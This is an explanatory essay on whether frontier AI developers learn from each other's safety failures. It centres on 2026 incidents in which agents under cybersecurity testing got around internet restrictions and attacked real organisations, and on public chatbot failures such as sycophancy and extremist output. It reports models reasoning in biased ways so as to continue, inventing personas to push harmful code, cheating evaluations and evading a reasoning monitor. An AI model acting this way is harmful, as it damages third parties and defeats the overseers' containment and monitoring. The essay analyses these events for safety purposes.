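# Do frontier AI developers benefit from each other's safety failures? Learning, catching up and competition

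## What could a developer gain from another developer's failures?

In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, searched the records of its own security tests because its rival OpenAI had just disclosed a serious failure in one of its tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins at outside organisations that the company had missed until then. Companies that build advanced AI watch one another closely, and a company that develops a technology second can copy what worked for the first and avoid what did not. Does that make the second company safer?

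A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. These companies' models increasingly work as agents, programs that take actions on a computer as well as answer questions. Before releasing a model, a developer tests whether it can do dangerous things, such as attack computer networks. It normally runs these tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the model from affecting outside systems. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permitted scope, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

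### Leaders, followers and spillover

The leader is the developer ahead on a given capability at a given date. A follower reaches the same capability later. No company holds either position permanently or in every area. A developer might have the best model for finding flaws in software but trail on mathematics or price. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*, a comparison from October 2026, gives commercial examples. A developer can lead on a public benchmark without earning revenue from it, or sell a cheap model that businesses use without leading on a reasoning test.

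A developer that is ahead of another will not necessarily fail before it. Anthropic learned from OpenAI's July failure, but the earliest break-in that Anthropic found dated from April, so it had already had a failure of its own without knowing it.

Spillover is knowledge that one developer produces and another benefits from without payment. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), a survey of the ways true information can do harm, describes how this ordinarily happens: a competitor can observe a rival's production and marketing, reverse-engineer its products, or hire away its staff. Firms defend themselves with patents, non-disclosure agreements, physical security and pay schemes that discourage people from leaving.

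Writing about military technology, Bostrom also suggests that secrets may leak faster the further ahead the leader gets. Suppose a country can keep only about one generation of weapons secret. Inventing new generations more quickly would then barely change its lead, but both sides would get more destructive weapons sooner. He gives no measurements to support this. If something similar holds for AI, a leader that speeds up its own progress would also speed up its followers' progress to some extent.

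Learning from another organisation's failure means changing one's own practice because of it, which takes more than reading about it. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), guidelines from a European association of safety and reliability specialists, cites a definition of organisational learning as the process through which organisations "encode inferences from history into routine behaviour". It also distinguishes single-loop learning, in which an organisation corrects the particular process that went wrong, from double-loop learning, in which it also questions the assumptions and policies that led to the failure. A developer that hears of a rival's leaky sandbox and checks its own for the same leak has done single-loop learning. Double-loop learning would also involve asking why it trusted sandboxes so much.

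The "because" in the definition is hard to establish, even with statistics. Developers change their practices all the time, and a change that follows a rival's failure may have come from a new law, a customer's complaint or a plan already under way. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* reports a test of the usual statistical method on simulated data in which no learning took place, and the method still returned strong, statistically significant results. With improved methods and real data on liver transplants, the researchers found no direct evidence of learning from failure. Other studies do find it. But this research mostly concerns organisations learning from their own failures, which ought to be easier than learning from another organisation's.

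A second-mover advantage is a net gain from acting after a rival, for example because the rival's mistakes are visible. A follower that avoids some of those mistakes also gives up any customers, revenue or reputation that an early start would have brought, so it could learn a great deal from a rival's failure and still lose by having waited. A developer could also learn from a rival's failure without waiting. Anthropic, for example, had been running cybersecurity tests since early 2025 and was not holding back to see how OpenAI fared.

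### What a leader gives away

When a leader releases a model or publishes an account of one, rivals may learn that something is possible, how the leader did it, and what went wrong along the way.

Knowing that something is possible can be valuable even without any details. Bostrom calls the associated risk an "idea hazard" and gives the example of the nuclear bomb. Once somebody has shown that such a bomb can work, others are more likely to try to build one, because they have much less fear of spending money on a dead end. The general idea may be all the guidance that a developer with the right staff and equipment needs. A leading developer can hardly keep this kind of information secret, since selling the product reveals it.

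A follower has less work to do if it knows how the leader succeeded. Bostrom calls the risk from specific details, such as a blueprint, a "data hazard". In AI, these details would include training methods, code and the trained model itself. Bostrom adds that a competitor may also imitate things that nobody wrote down as instructions, such as a firm's processes or how it organises its people.

Both kinds of knowledge help a follower reach the capability sooner, even if it is dangerous, and neither guarantees that the follower will also have the leader's safeguards. Knowing what went wrong, by contrast, does little to help a follower build the capability but helps it a good deal in working out what it should check. For example, a follower that knows how a rival's test got out of control can inspect its own tests before running them with a stronger model.

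In practice, a report of one failure can offer more than one kind of gain. OpenAI attributed the break-in in July to a combination of its models, including an unreleased one more capable than its GPT‑5.6 Sol. This explanation was both a warning and an announcement of what the newest models could do. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic said its AI models hacked into other companies’ systems during testing*, described the event as the first real-world example of something experts had long warned about. Readers of such a report learn that this kind of failure is possible, whether they want to prevent it or reproduce it.

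A follower can also use what it learns from a rival's safety failure to move faster. If it fixes the one weakness that the failure exposed and takes this as a reason to cut short its wider testing, it may end up no safer than before. Knowledge of failures may therefore make rivals safer, but how much depends on how they use the time it saves them.

### Six conditions for learning from a rival's failure

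ESReDA divides learning from incidents into reporting, analysis, planning corrective actions, carrying them out and monitoring whether they worked. Learning is not effective, in its view, unless the organisation completes every step. Learning from somebody else's incident asks for more, since the news has to reach a competitor first. Six things have to go right:

1. somebody notices the failure;
2. the developer discloses it;
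3. the explanation is correct;
4. the fault is relevant to the rival's own systems;
5. the rival acts in time;
6. the rival, and everyone else, survives the failure.

If each of the six conditions held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all six would hold only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). At eight times in ten, the figure drops to about 26%. These numbers are illustrative, and the conditions are not really independent, but a system can lose about half its lessons even when every part works fairly well.

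Safety failures can be hard to notice. Neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that ran the tests with it had spotted the three break-ins, and nor had the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach. Anthropic could look back because it had kept the records, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) warns that many AI developers keep activity data only briefly or not at all, in which case the evidence may be gone before anyone looks for it.

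Disclosure conflicts more directly with a company's interests. Margaryan, Littlejohn and Stanton, who study learning from incidents at work, write that in industry somebody usually reports an incident, investigators look for the causes, and the organisation circulates "learning points" among its own staff, but only sometimes to other organisations. AI appears to be no better. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes lessons about AI failures as "learned in isolation and shared inconsistently, if at all". Public databases of AI incidents don't solve this problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that they record harms only once these are public, and mostly after a product's release, so they miss a near miss inside a laboratory unless the laboratory discloses it. One disclosure may make the next one easier, though. According to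 Straight Arrow's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*, some security experts suggested that OpenAI's announcement gave Anthropic an opening to discuss its own mistakes. This is plausible, but it is a guess about motives.

A wrong explanation of a failure can be worse than none, because it leads rivals to fix the wrong thing. ESReDA lists analyses that stop at direct causes as a symptom of a failure to learn. It also describes a common assumption that a big accident must come from a big mistake, and the pressure to find the person who made it. When an AI agent fails, the cause may be the model, its instructions, the sandbox or a contractor, and often several of these at once. Anthropic judged its own incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (roughly, the model's tendency to act as its developers intend), but acknowledged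 that no sharp line separates the two. A rival will inspect its test environments if it accepts this explanation, or look harder at how it trains its models if it has doubts. The company giving the explanation also has a stake in the conclusion, because a faulty setup is easier to repair and to admit than a faulty model.

How much a developer can learn from another's failure depends partly on how alike the two are. Toft and Reynolds (2005), in *General organisational learning*, list "organisational isomorphism", meaning similarity between organisations, among the factors that affect learning from disasters. Frontier developers resemble one another a good deal, which should make their failures more instructive to each other. They build similar systems by similar methods, and where they also share suppliers they risk a common-cause failure, in which the same fault appears at several organisations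 because they depend on the same supplier, method or tool. But each developer has to judge the resemblance for itself, and it is tempting to find differences. Anthropic's own post lists several between its incidents and OpenAI's, including that OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment while Anthropic's used a connection that somebody had left open. These differences are real, but if Anthropic had reasoned from them in advance, it could have concluded that it had nothing to look for.

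A rival that learns of a failure must also act on it soon enough to avoid repeating it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to observable responses or corrective action. The true share is probably higher, because companies may fix problems without disclosing it, but nobody outside them can say by how much. The time a developer has to act depends on how far behind it is. A developer a year behind has a year to change its practice before its own models can fail in the same way. One a few weeks behind has almost no time, and one that is level may already have had the same failure.

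The last and most important possible gain is survival. ESReDA observes that high-hazard organisations cannot allow themselves to learn by trial and error. A developer can avoid this problem by learning from a rival's errors, but only if the harm stays with the rival. In a shared hazard, the harm falls on all developers, or on everyone, whichever developer causes it. Catastrophes attract attention and money for investigation, as ESReDA notes, but they are rare, while minor incidents are common but get less attention. The failures a developer is most likely to notice at a rival are therefore also the ones that could harm it most.

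### Why followers might not learn

But a follower may have less room for caution than a leader, even when it has more information. A leader can spend some of its lead on testing and stay ahead, while a follower that spends the same weeks on testing falls further behind, with investors and customers watching. AI Central's *Profitable Panic* quotes Mark Chen, a senior executive at OpenAI, telling MIT Technology Review that the company would not "take ourselves far off the frontier". OpenAI had by then paused training of its most advanced models over its own incidents. If a company that had suffered the failures felt bound to keep up, a rival that had only read about them would presumably feel more pressure to do so. IBTimes Australia noted that new products kept arriving in early October 2026, weeks after the heads of the leading companies had publicly endorsed an essay calling for a slower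 pace.

A developer may also regard a rival's failure as that rival's problem. ESReDA calls this "self-centeredness" and lists it among the symptoms of a failure to learn. The AI commentator thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, reports the impression, from conversations with Anthropic staff, that many of them expect to muddle through because they are "better at operational excellence unlike those other idiots". This is one writer's paraphrase of private talk, and he rates Anthropic's safety culture above that of other developers, but the attitude he describes would keep a developer from learning from a rival's failures. Good examples may not spread easily either. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* reported Shaya Zarkesh's view that Anthropic's safety standards may have little effect on competitors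 without trust and cooperation.

Some evidence, however, suggests that developers do not simply ignore each other's failures. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), although a statement about cooperation is not yet a change in practice. Anthropic's review was a change in practice, so it is stronger evidence. The review is less informative about whether a competitor's failure makes a developer slow down. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests at the first signs of trouble, but by then it had found a problem of its own. A developer delaying a valuable release purely because of something that happened at a competitor would be much stronger evidence.

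## What did other developers learn from OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face?

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems, and five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had done it while taking a security test. Over the next two months Anthropic, Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also broken into outside systems during tests, though for a different reason.

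There is good evidence that other developers searched their records after the break-in and found past failures of their own that they had missed. The evidence that they corrected the causes is mostly the companies' own word. The evidence that they are better able to prevent the next failure is poor. Prevention is harder because the next failure will probably look somewhat different.

### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

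The first signs came in May, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. Agents in training runs had been looking for ways around OpenAI's limits on internet access. Some had found one by 26 May, and around then an internal team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert during a security test. The staff on call traced the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' activity brought down an internal service, and responders found signs that it had been taken over. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew of and resumed its security tests on 7 July.

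The next day, agents reached the internet again by another route. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's live systems while trying to solve their test. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It adds that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not seen the significance of some of the agents' actions.

OpenAI had the logs, and its staff had seen the trouble first-hand, yet it fixed the specific weakness and missed the general problem. A rival might examine the same events with fewer preconceptions, but it has far less information about them.

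Hugging Face's notice of 16 July gave other developers little information. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent was responsible but not which model powered it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking on its own data. OpenAI linked the breach to its own model on 20 July, after a new alert, and disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

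In that disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it had been running an internal test with some safeguards lowered, and that the models had escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw. It called these findings preliminary, and they did not include the warnings of May and June. Rivals could therefore learn on 21 July that a sandbox might fail, but had to wait until late August to learn that OpenAI's staff had seen trouble weeks earlier and let a test go on. Executives at other AI companies wanted more details, and Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date for it.

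### Anthropic searches its own records

On 23 July, before it had the details of OpenAI's break-in, Anthropic began checking whether Claude had ever reached the internet from a test environment that should have had no connection. It went through 141,006 runs (single attempts by a model at a test) in which this could have happened. It found worrying records on the first day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the second day it had identified three incidents.

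These incidents came from six runs. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same organisation. The model reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data, which was the most serious effect of any of the incidents. The other two runs involved Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model. Each time, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a machine to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had wrongly told it that it had no internet access.

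Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Someone reading the records at random would have had to read roughly 55,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding even one of the six. Anthropic couldn't count on outside complaints either, since the two affected organisations it reached had noticed nothing. When failures are this rare, it helps a lot to know what to search for, and Anthropic learned that from OpenAI's disclosure.

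Anthropic's search was fast, but the AI agent it used to pick out the relevant records missed some. The company discovered this in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and was preparing to review the incidents. The missed records showed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It happened about three months before the April break-in that had seemed to be the earliest.

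Anthropic disclosed this incident in September, along with the results of a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts, including records of training and of many tests unrelated to security. A first pass picked out 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Claude had broken into real systems in January, about six months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so Anthropic was, in a sense, the first to fail in this way. Other developers learned from OpenAI's break-in because Hugging Face noticed it and said so. Neither Anthropic nor its rivals could learn from Claude's earlier break-ins while nobody knew about them.

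### One fault at four developers

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests from one supplier, Irregular, a security company that leading developers hire to test their models before release. The models were told they had no internet access, but Irregular's machines were connected. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* concentrates on one scenario, in which the made-up company that the models had to attack shared its name with a real website. Irregular attributes this to human error. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a few the model targeted the real site.

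Anthropic told Irregular about the problem on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had attacked a real website in the same way, and OpenAI (2026) reported this on 4 August. On 5 August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had breached a company during an Irregular test. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that Irregular would not go into details when The Record asked whether the fault had affected any other clients.

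On 18 September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. According to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, Irregular said the same day that all four developers' breaches were part of the same issue, and that it had told the developers in late July.

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the incidents were largely a problem at one supplier, though they had looked like four companies losing control of four models. She is right about the open connection, which makes the incidents a clear example of a common-cause failure. But the faulty connection does not explain everything the models did with it. She also dates the incidents to May, which fits Google's but not Anthropic's.

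The break-in at Hugging Face was a separate matter, because OpenAI ran that test itself, on its own machines. Incidents at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had yet another cause. Fixing one of these problems would not have prevented the others.

| | Hugging Face break-in | Irregular's tests | AISI's July tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran or built the test | OpenAI | Irregular, for four developers | AISI |
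| Did anyone intend open internet access? | No, the models got around the controls | No, a faulty set-up left it open | Yes |
| Known dates | 11 to 13 July 2026 | From January 2026 | 25 to 28 July 2026 |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in its review | AISI's security team |

### What would Irregular's notice have revealed by itself?

OpenAI learned of its failure in Irregular's tests from Irregular, a supplier. Irregular says it also told the other developers, except Anthropic, about theirs, so these companies did not need to study a rival's mistake to find their own. Anthropic had urged other developers to carry out a search like its own, but neither The Record's report on Meta nor The Business Times' report on Google mentions one.

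The notice, however, depended on Anthropic's search. Anthropic says that neither company had known about the open connection before then, and Irregular says that it acted after working with one of its customers. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look, Anthropic told Irregular, and Irregular told the other developers. This was spillover for Meta and Google, while OpenAI learned something about its own models that it had apparently not found for itself.

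If Irregular had discovered the fault on its own, without the break-in at Hugging Face, it could have checked its logs fully and notified Anthropic of all four incidents there, since all four came from Irregular's tests. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found nothing comparable elsewhere. OpenAI's example therefore led to the discovery of no serious incidents that a good supplier could not have found. But it gave Irregular and its customers a reason to look, after about six months in which neither had looked hard enough.

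A developer could not have learned from a notice whether its other test environments had the same hole, though, and Anthropic had to check that for itself. The notice would also have come from Irregular, which had a commercial interest in making the problem sound small. In its August post, Irregular traced the issue to a single test scenario and maintained that the cases were not materially separate incidents, but Anthropic describes three incidents in three different fictional scenarios, followed by a fourth. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He also pointed out that the post had no dates and named nobody responsible for the repairs, so an outsider could not check any of it.

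Irregular also wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". But Google, which Irregular later said was an affected customer, did not comment publicly until several weeks after the post. Anyone relying on the post in August would have wrongly counted three affected developers.

OpenAI's experience also suggests that a developer can seriously investigate its own failure and still miss a related one. OpenAI had been reviewing its models' activity since 20 July. On 28 July it reported a few less serious cases from other tests and nothing on the scale of Hugging Face. It received Irregular's notice the next day. OpenAI does not say whether it had the records of Irregular's tests, so it may have missed the failure more from lack of access than from lack of attention. Anthropic's review had included its outside partners' tests from the start.

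### Google's reasons for saying nothing

Google knew about its three break-ins for about seven weeks before it confirmed them. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), it felt the break-ins had done no damage and so did not require public disclosure. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said the company had made sure the three affected organisations knew, and that the model had stopped in all three cases. A spokesperson said Google had also notified the authorities.

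Google has a reasonable argument. Anthropic had disclosed the open connection on 30 July and Irregular had already closed it, so another announcement would not have protected anyone from that particular fault.

But whether an incident caused damage is a poor guide to whether others could learn from it. Gemini guessed a password and got into a real company's service, and whether a break-in like that causes damage depends partly on what the password happens to protect. In August, before Google's case was known, security professionals were complaining that disclosures after the summer's incidents fell short of normal practice elsewhere in the technology industry.

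By staying silent, Google also withheld some evidence from its rivals. Throughout August, Anthropic was still working out how far the test environment was to blame for its incidents and how far its models were. Knowing how a fourth developer's model had behaved in the same supplier's tests would have helped, especially as that model reportedly stopped. Adkins said in September that the breaches highlight the importance of training models to act responsibly. Other developers could have used that lesson sooner, since it concerns models rather than suppliers.

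### Correcting the cause

All the companies say they have fixed problems or plan to. Irregular disabled the affected test, reviewed its logs and promised closer monitoring and a white paper on running such tests safely. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, who may have internet access and when a test has to stop. Anthropic now has requirements for outside partners who run its unreleased models without the usual safeguards, which they must meet before they start, and it has added monitors that can block an agent while it is working.

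These steps deal with the open connection. Whether they also deal with the cause depends on what the cause was, and Anthropic changed its mind about that. In July it had judged the failure mostly operational because it thought Claude believed it was in a simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

The change came out of experiments in which Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the record of the Mythos 5 incident and altered the evidence in front of it. When the researchers made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but carried on much as before. It stopped only when they gave it unambiguous evidence. They also showed separate copies of the model individual pieces of output from the incident, without the history.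 Those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the incident.

Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their task recklessly and had tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, which it calls biased reasoning. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the task, and it still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But a rival that acted on the July explanation alone may have fixed only its test environments. In August, Irregular said that its incident revealed nothing notable about any specific model's behaviour.

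Nobody outside these companies has yet confirmed that the repairs work. For one developer, Anthropic, the best prospect of an independent view is its agreement with METR. The agreement gives METR access to records outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with it. It runs for eight weeks at first, and the two sides can extend it.

### Could anyone prevent the next failure?

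On 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure, AISI began a round of security tests in which the models had access to the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* makes clear that this access was deliberate. It was standard in AISI's security testing and let the models download tools and work under conditions like those of a human attacker. AISI had also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full capabilities.

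In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations without AISI's permission. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to argue for it, but a human reviewer rejected the code. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of the 43 runs that used it, and OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and ended the tests within an hour. Its investigation found no resulting harm.

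AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It had some reason to revisit it on 21 July, when it published its own finding that models cheated in all of its cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI's disclosure, published the same day, showed that models would attack a real company if this helped them with a test, which is a greater worry when the models have unrestricted internet access. AISI may have thought that the disclosure did not apply to its own environment, which was open by design, because OpenAI's models had got out of a closed one.

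By Friday 24 July, Anthropic had an even more relevant finding, that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems when a test left it online. AISI began testing the same model with an open internet connection the next day. Neither Anthropic's post nor AISI's incident report mentions a warning between the two organisations in those days. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July. The delay was short and included a weekend, but AISI had started and stopped its tests by then. AISI has since decided to make staff justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. On 1 October it published an account of its other security changes and the work that remains.

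AISI tests models but doesn't develop them, so its July runs are only indirect evidence of how rivals respond to each other. OpenAI is a more direct and demanding test, since it knew more about the Hugging Face break-in than anyone else. Its August technical report set out a plan for better containment and monitoring. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got past a restriction on internet access on 20 September and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused other work with its most capable models.

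Sending a question to a chatbot is far less serious than breaking into a company. OpenAI also responded better than in June, when on-call staff let a test continue. It seems to have become quicker to act on this kind of failure, though it still can't rule it out. AISI's tests also suggest that the models remain prone to such failures. In September, it found that OpenAI's newer GPT‑6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than OpenAI's previous models, though only in simulations.

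Anthropic tried to learn from OpenAI's failure by basing a test situation on the break-in at Hugging Face. It also built tests that recreate parts of its own incidents. Unlike a search of old records, Anthropic can repeat these tests on any future model before release. In a simulated version of one of Anthropic's own incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so roughly 30% of the time.

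The drop is encouraging, but it should not all be credited to the events of July. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had generally been declining across its released models since the Claude 4 series. It suspects that changes in training are the reason, but could not identify a single root cause. Anthropic also tested a new kind of monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning after the fact, on the records of the earlier incidents. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

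In any case, it is hard to show that a rare failure has become less likely. If break-ins still occurred once in 23,500 runs, a developer would have about a 5% chance of getting through 70,000 runs without one. It would therefore need roughly that many runs without a break-in before it could claim with much confidence to have improved. These figures are rough because the rate in Irregular's faulty tests was probably higher than in the whole set that Anthropic searched, and four of the six runs had the same target.

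### One episode and nothing to compare it with

The evidence that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search is about as strong as this kind of evidence gets. Few other events in the episode have such a clear cause. Anthropic gives the disclosure as its reason for searching, the dates fit, and within two days it found what it had overlooked for months.

The best way to test whether a rival's failure makes developers safer would be to compare developers that heard about it with similar developers that did not. That isn't possible here, because all the large developers saw the same news in the same week, and four of them had the same supplier. At the same time, their models were improving, journalists were asking questions, and several companies were pausing tests or training. Any of these could explain a drop in break-ins in 2027.

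The public record is also selective. A developer that searched its files and found nothing has little reason to announce it, and one that never searched has even less. Google had something to report and kept quiet until a newspaper found out. Other developers may have learned more from the Hugging Face break-in than Anthropic did, or ignored it completely, and the public record would not show it.

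## Do chatbot makers avoid repeating each other's public failures?

When a chatbot abuses its users, screenshots reach every rival within hours, whereas developers had to wait weeks for a proper explanation of the 2026 testing incidents. Failures in released products should therefore be easier to learn from, especially since the companies' products are so similar.

Chatbot makers have repeated each other's public failures. Abusive output, flattery and harm to teenagers each appeared at other companies after a well-publicised first case. Most of the recorded changes followed a company's own incident or a lawsuit against it. Companies probably did learn something from their rivals, but this is hard to confirm because avoided failures are nearly impossible to observe.

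### Abusive and extremist output

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter and learned from them. Within a day users got it to post racist and pro-Nazi messages, and Microsoft took it offline. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft apologised and said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious users. Five days later Microsoft accidentally re-released the bot during a test, and Tay misbehaved again.

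Microsoft's next public failure was Bing chat, which it built on an OpenAI model and launched in February 2023. In long conversations, Bing threatened users and told a New York Times journalist that it loved him. Within days, Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges. When Google opened its Bard chatbot to the public in March, it also capped the number of exchanges. Google may have learned this from Bing, or it may have found the same weakness in its own tests. Google still had a similar failure in November 2024, when a student asked Bard's successor, Gemini, for help with homework and it told the student to die.

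The most extreme case since Tay came from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok posts on X (formerly Twitter). Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that over the July 4 weekend in 2025, xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them. By July 8 Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI removed the instruction that day. xAI apologized and blamed an update containing old code that had made Grok susceptible to users' posts, including extremist ones, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

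Tay had failed in a similar way on the same social network nine years earlier. It is one of the best-known failures in AI, so xAI presumably knew about it. The causes differed somewhat, because Tay's users set out to corrupt it, while xAI itself had loosened Grok's instructions. A developer that remembered Tay only as a case of malicious users could have missed the danger.

xAI also had a much more recent warning of its own. In May 2025 Grok had begun raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and promised stricter review of such changes. Less than two months later, another change to the instructions preceded a worse failure. If xAI learned so little from its own mistake, it is not surprising that it learned little from Microsoft's.

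OpenAI and Anthropic have had no public failure quite like Grok's, but this is weak evidence that they learned from Tay. Their chatbots mostly talk to one person at a time, so they have had far fewer chances to pick up extremist views from a crowd and repeat them in public.

### Flattery after GPT-4o

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

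OpenAI published many details that rivals could learn from. The software developer Simon Willison found its first explanation thin, but compared the second to a good postmortem of a technical outage (Willison, 2025). OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had helped weaken the signals that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and its other results looked good, so it released the model.

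Anthropic says it has tested Claude for sycophancy since 2022, before OpenAI's failure, so those tests don't count as learning from it. Anthropic researchers also published a paper in 2023 on how training on human preferences can encourage sycophancy. If anything, OpenAI had failed to learn enough from that research.

xAI did know that sycophancy was a problem. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), which it published less than seven months after OpenAI's withdrawal, lists it among the "concerning propensities" that the company measures. The measured rate had gone up, from 0.07 for Grok 4 to 0.19 for the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*. Gizmodo gives 0.23 for the version that does not. xAI had the test that OpenAI had lacked, got a worse result than before and released the model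 anyway. Within days Grok was lavishly praising Musk, and VentureBeat reports that some critics saw this as a repeat of earlier failures.

Companies may also have noticed how many people liked GPT‑4o. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT‑5 in August 2025, users complained that the new model lacked the personality they were attached to. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, reports that OpenAI brought GPT‑4o back for paying users and later promised a version of ChatGPT that behaved more like it. That autumn, more and more AI companies seemed to be moving in the same direction.

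Anthropic reports a trade-off between making a chatbot friendly and keeping it from flattering users, though a chatbot can be friendly without flattery. It asked its models to continue older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had trained to push back more, corrected course 37% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did so 10% of the time, probably because Anthropic had trained it to push back less after finding that pushback could feel excessive.

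The strength of the commercial pressure depends on what users want, and the evidence conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic AI became keener to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared an ordinary chatbot with one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic one slightly less useful and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again. Both results could be right, because the ordinary chatbot was already fairly sycophantic. Users may like the current amount of flattery and not want more, in which case companies have little commercial reason to increase or remove it.

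### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results on 27 August. Anthropic used a version of Claude to play users in thousands of simulated conversations, and another copy of Claude to score the replies. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that every model except OpenAI's o3 struggled with sycophancy to some degree.

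Some models also encouraged simulated users who seemed delusional. The models usually disagreed at first and suggested that the user seek help, but became encouraging after a few turns. This was especially common in OpenAI's GPT‑4.1 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4. Bowman and colleagues warn that the absolute scores mean little because they depend on a fairly arbitrary set of scenarios. The tests also left out the extra instructions and filters used in ChatGPT.

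Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, less than four weeks after OpenAI withdrew its GPT‑4o update. Most of Opus 4's training must already have been over when OpenAI withdrew the update, so it would be unfair to treat Opus 4's result as a failure to learn from GPT‑4o.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude in return, but not for flattery. The tests covered four areas: obeying the developer's instructions over a user's, resisting attempts to bypass safeguards, avoiding made-up answers, and scheming. Claude did slightly better than o3 when a user's instructions conflicted with the developer's, but resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards less well. It declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in the tests for made-up answers.

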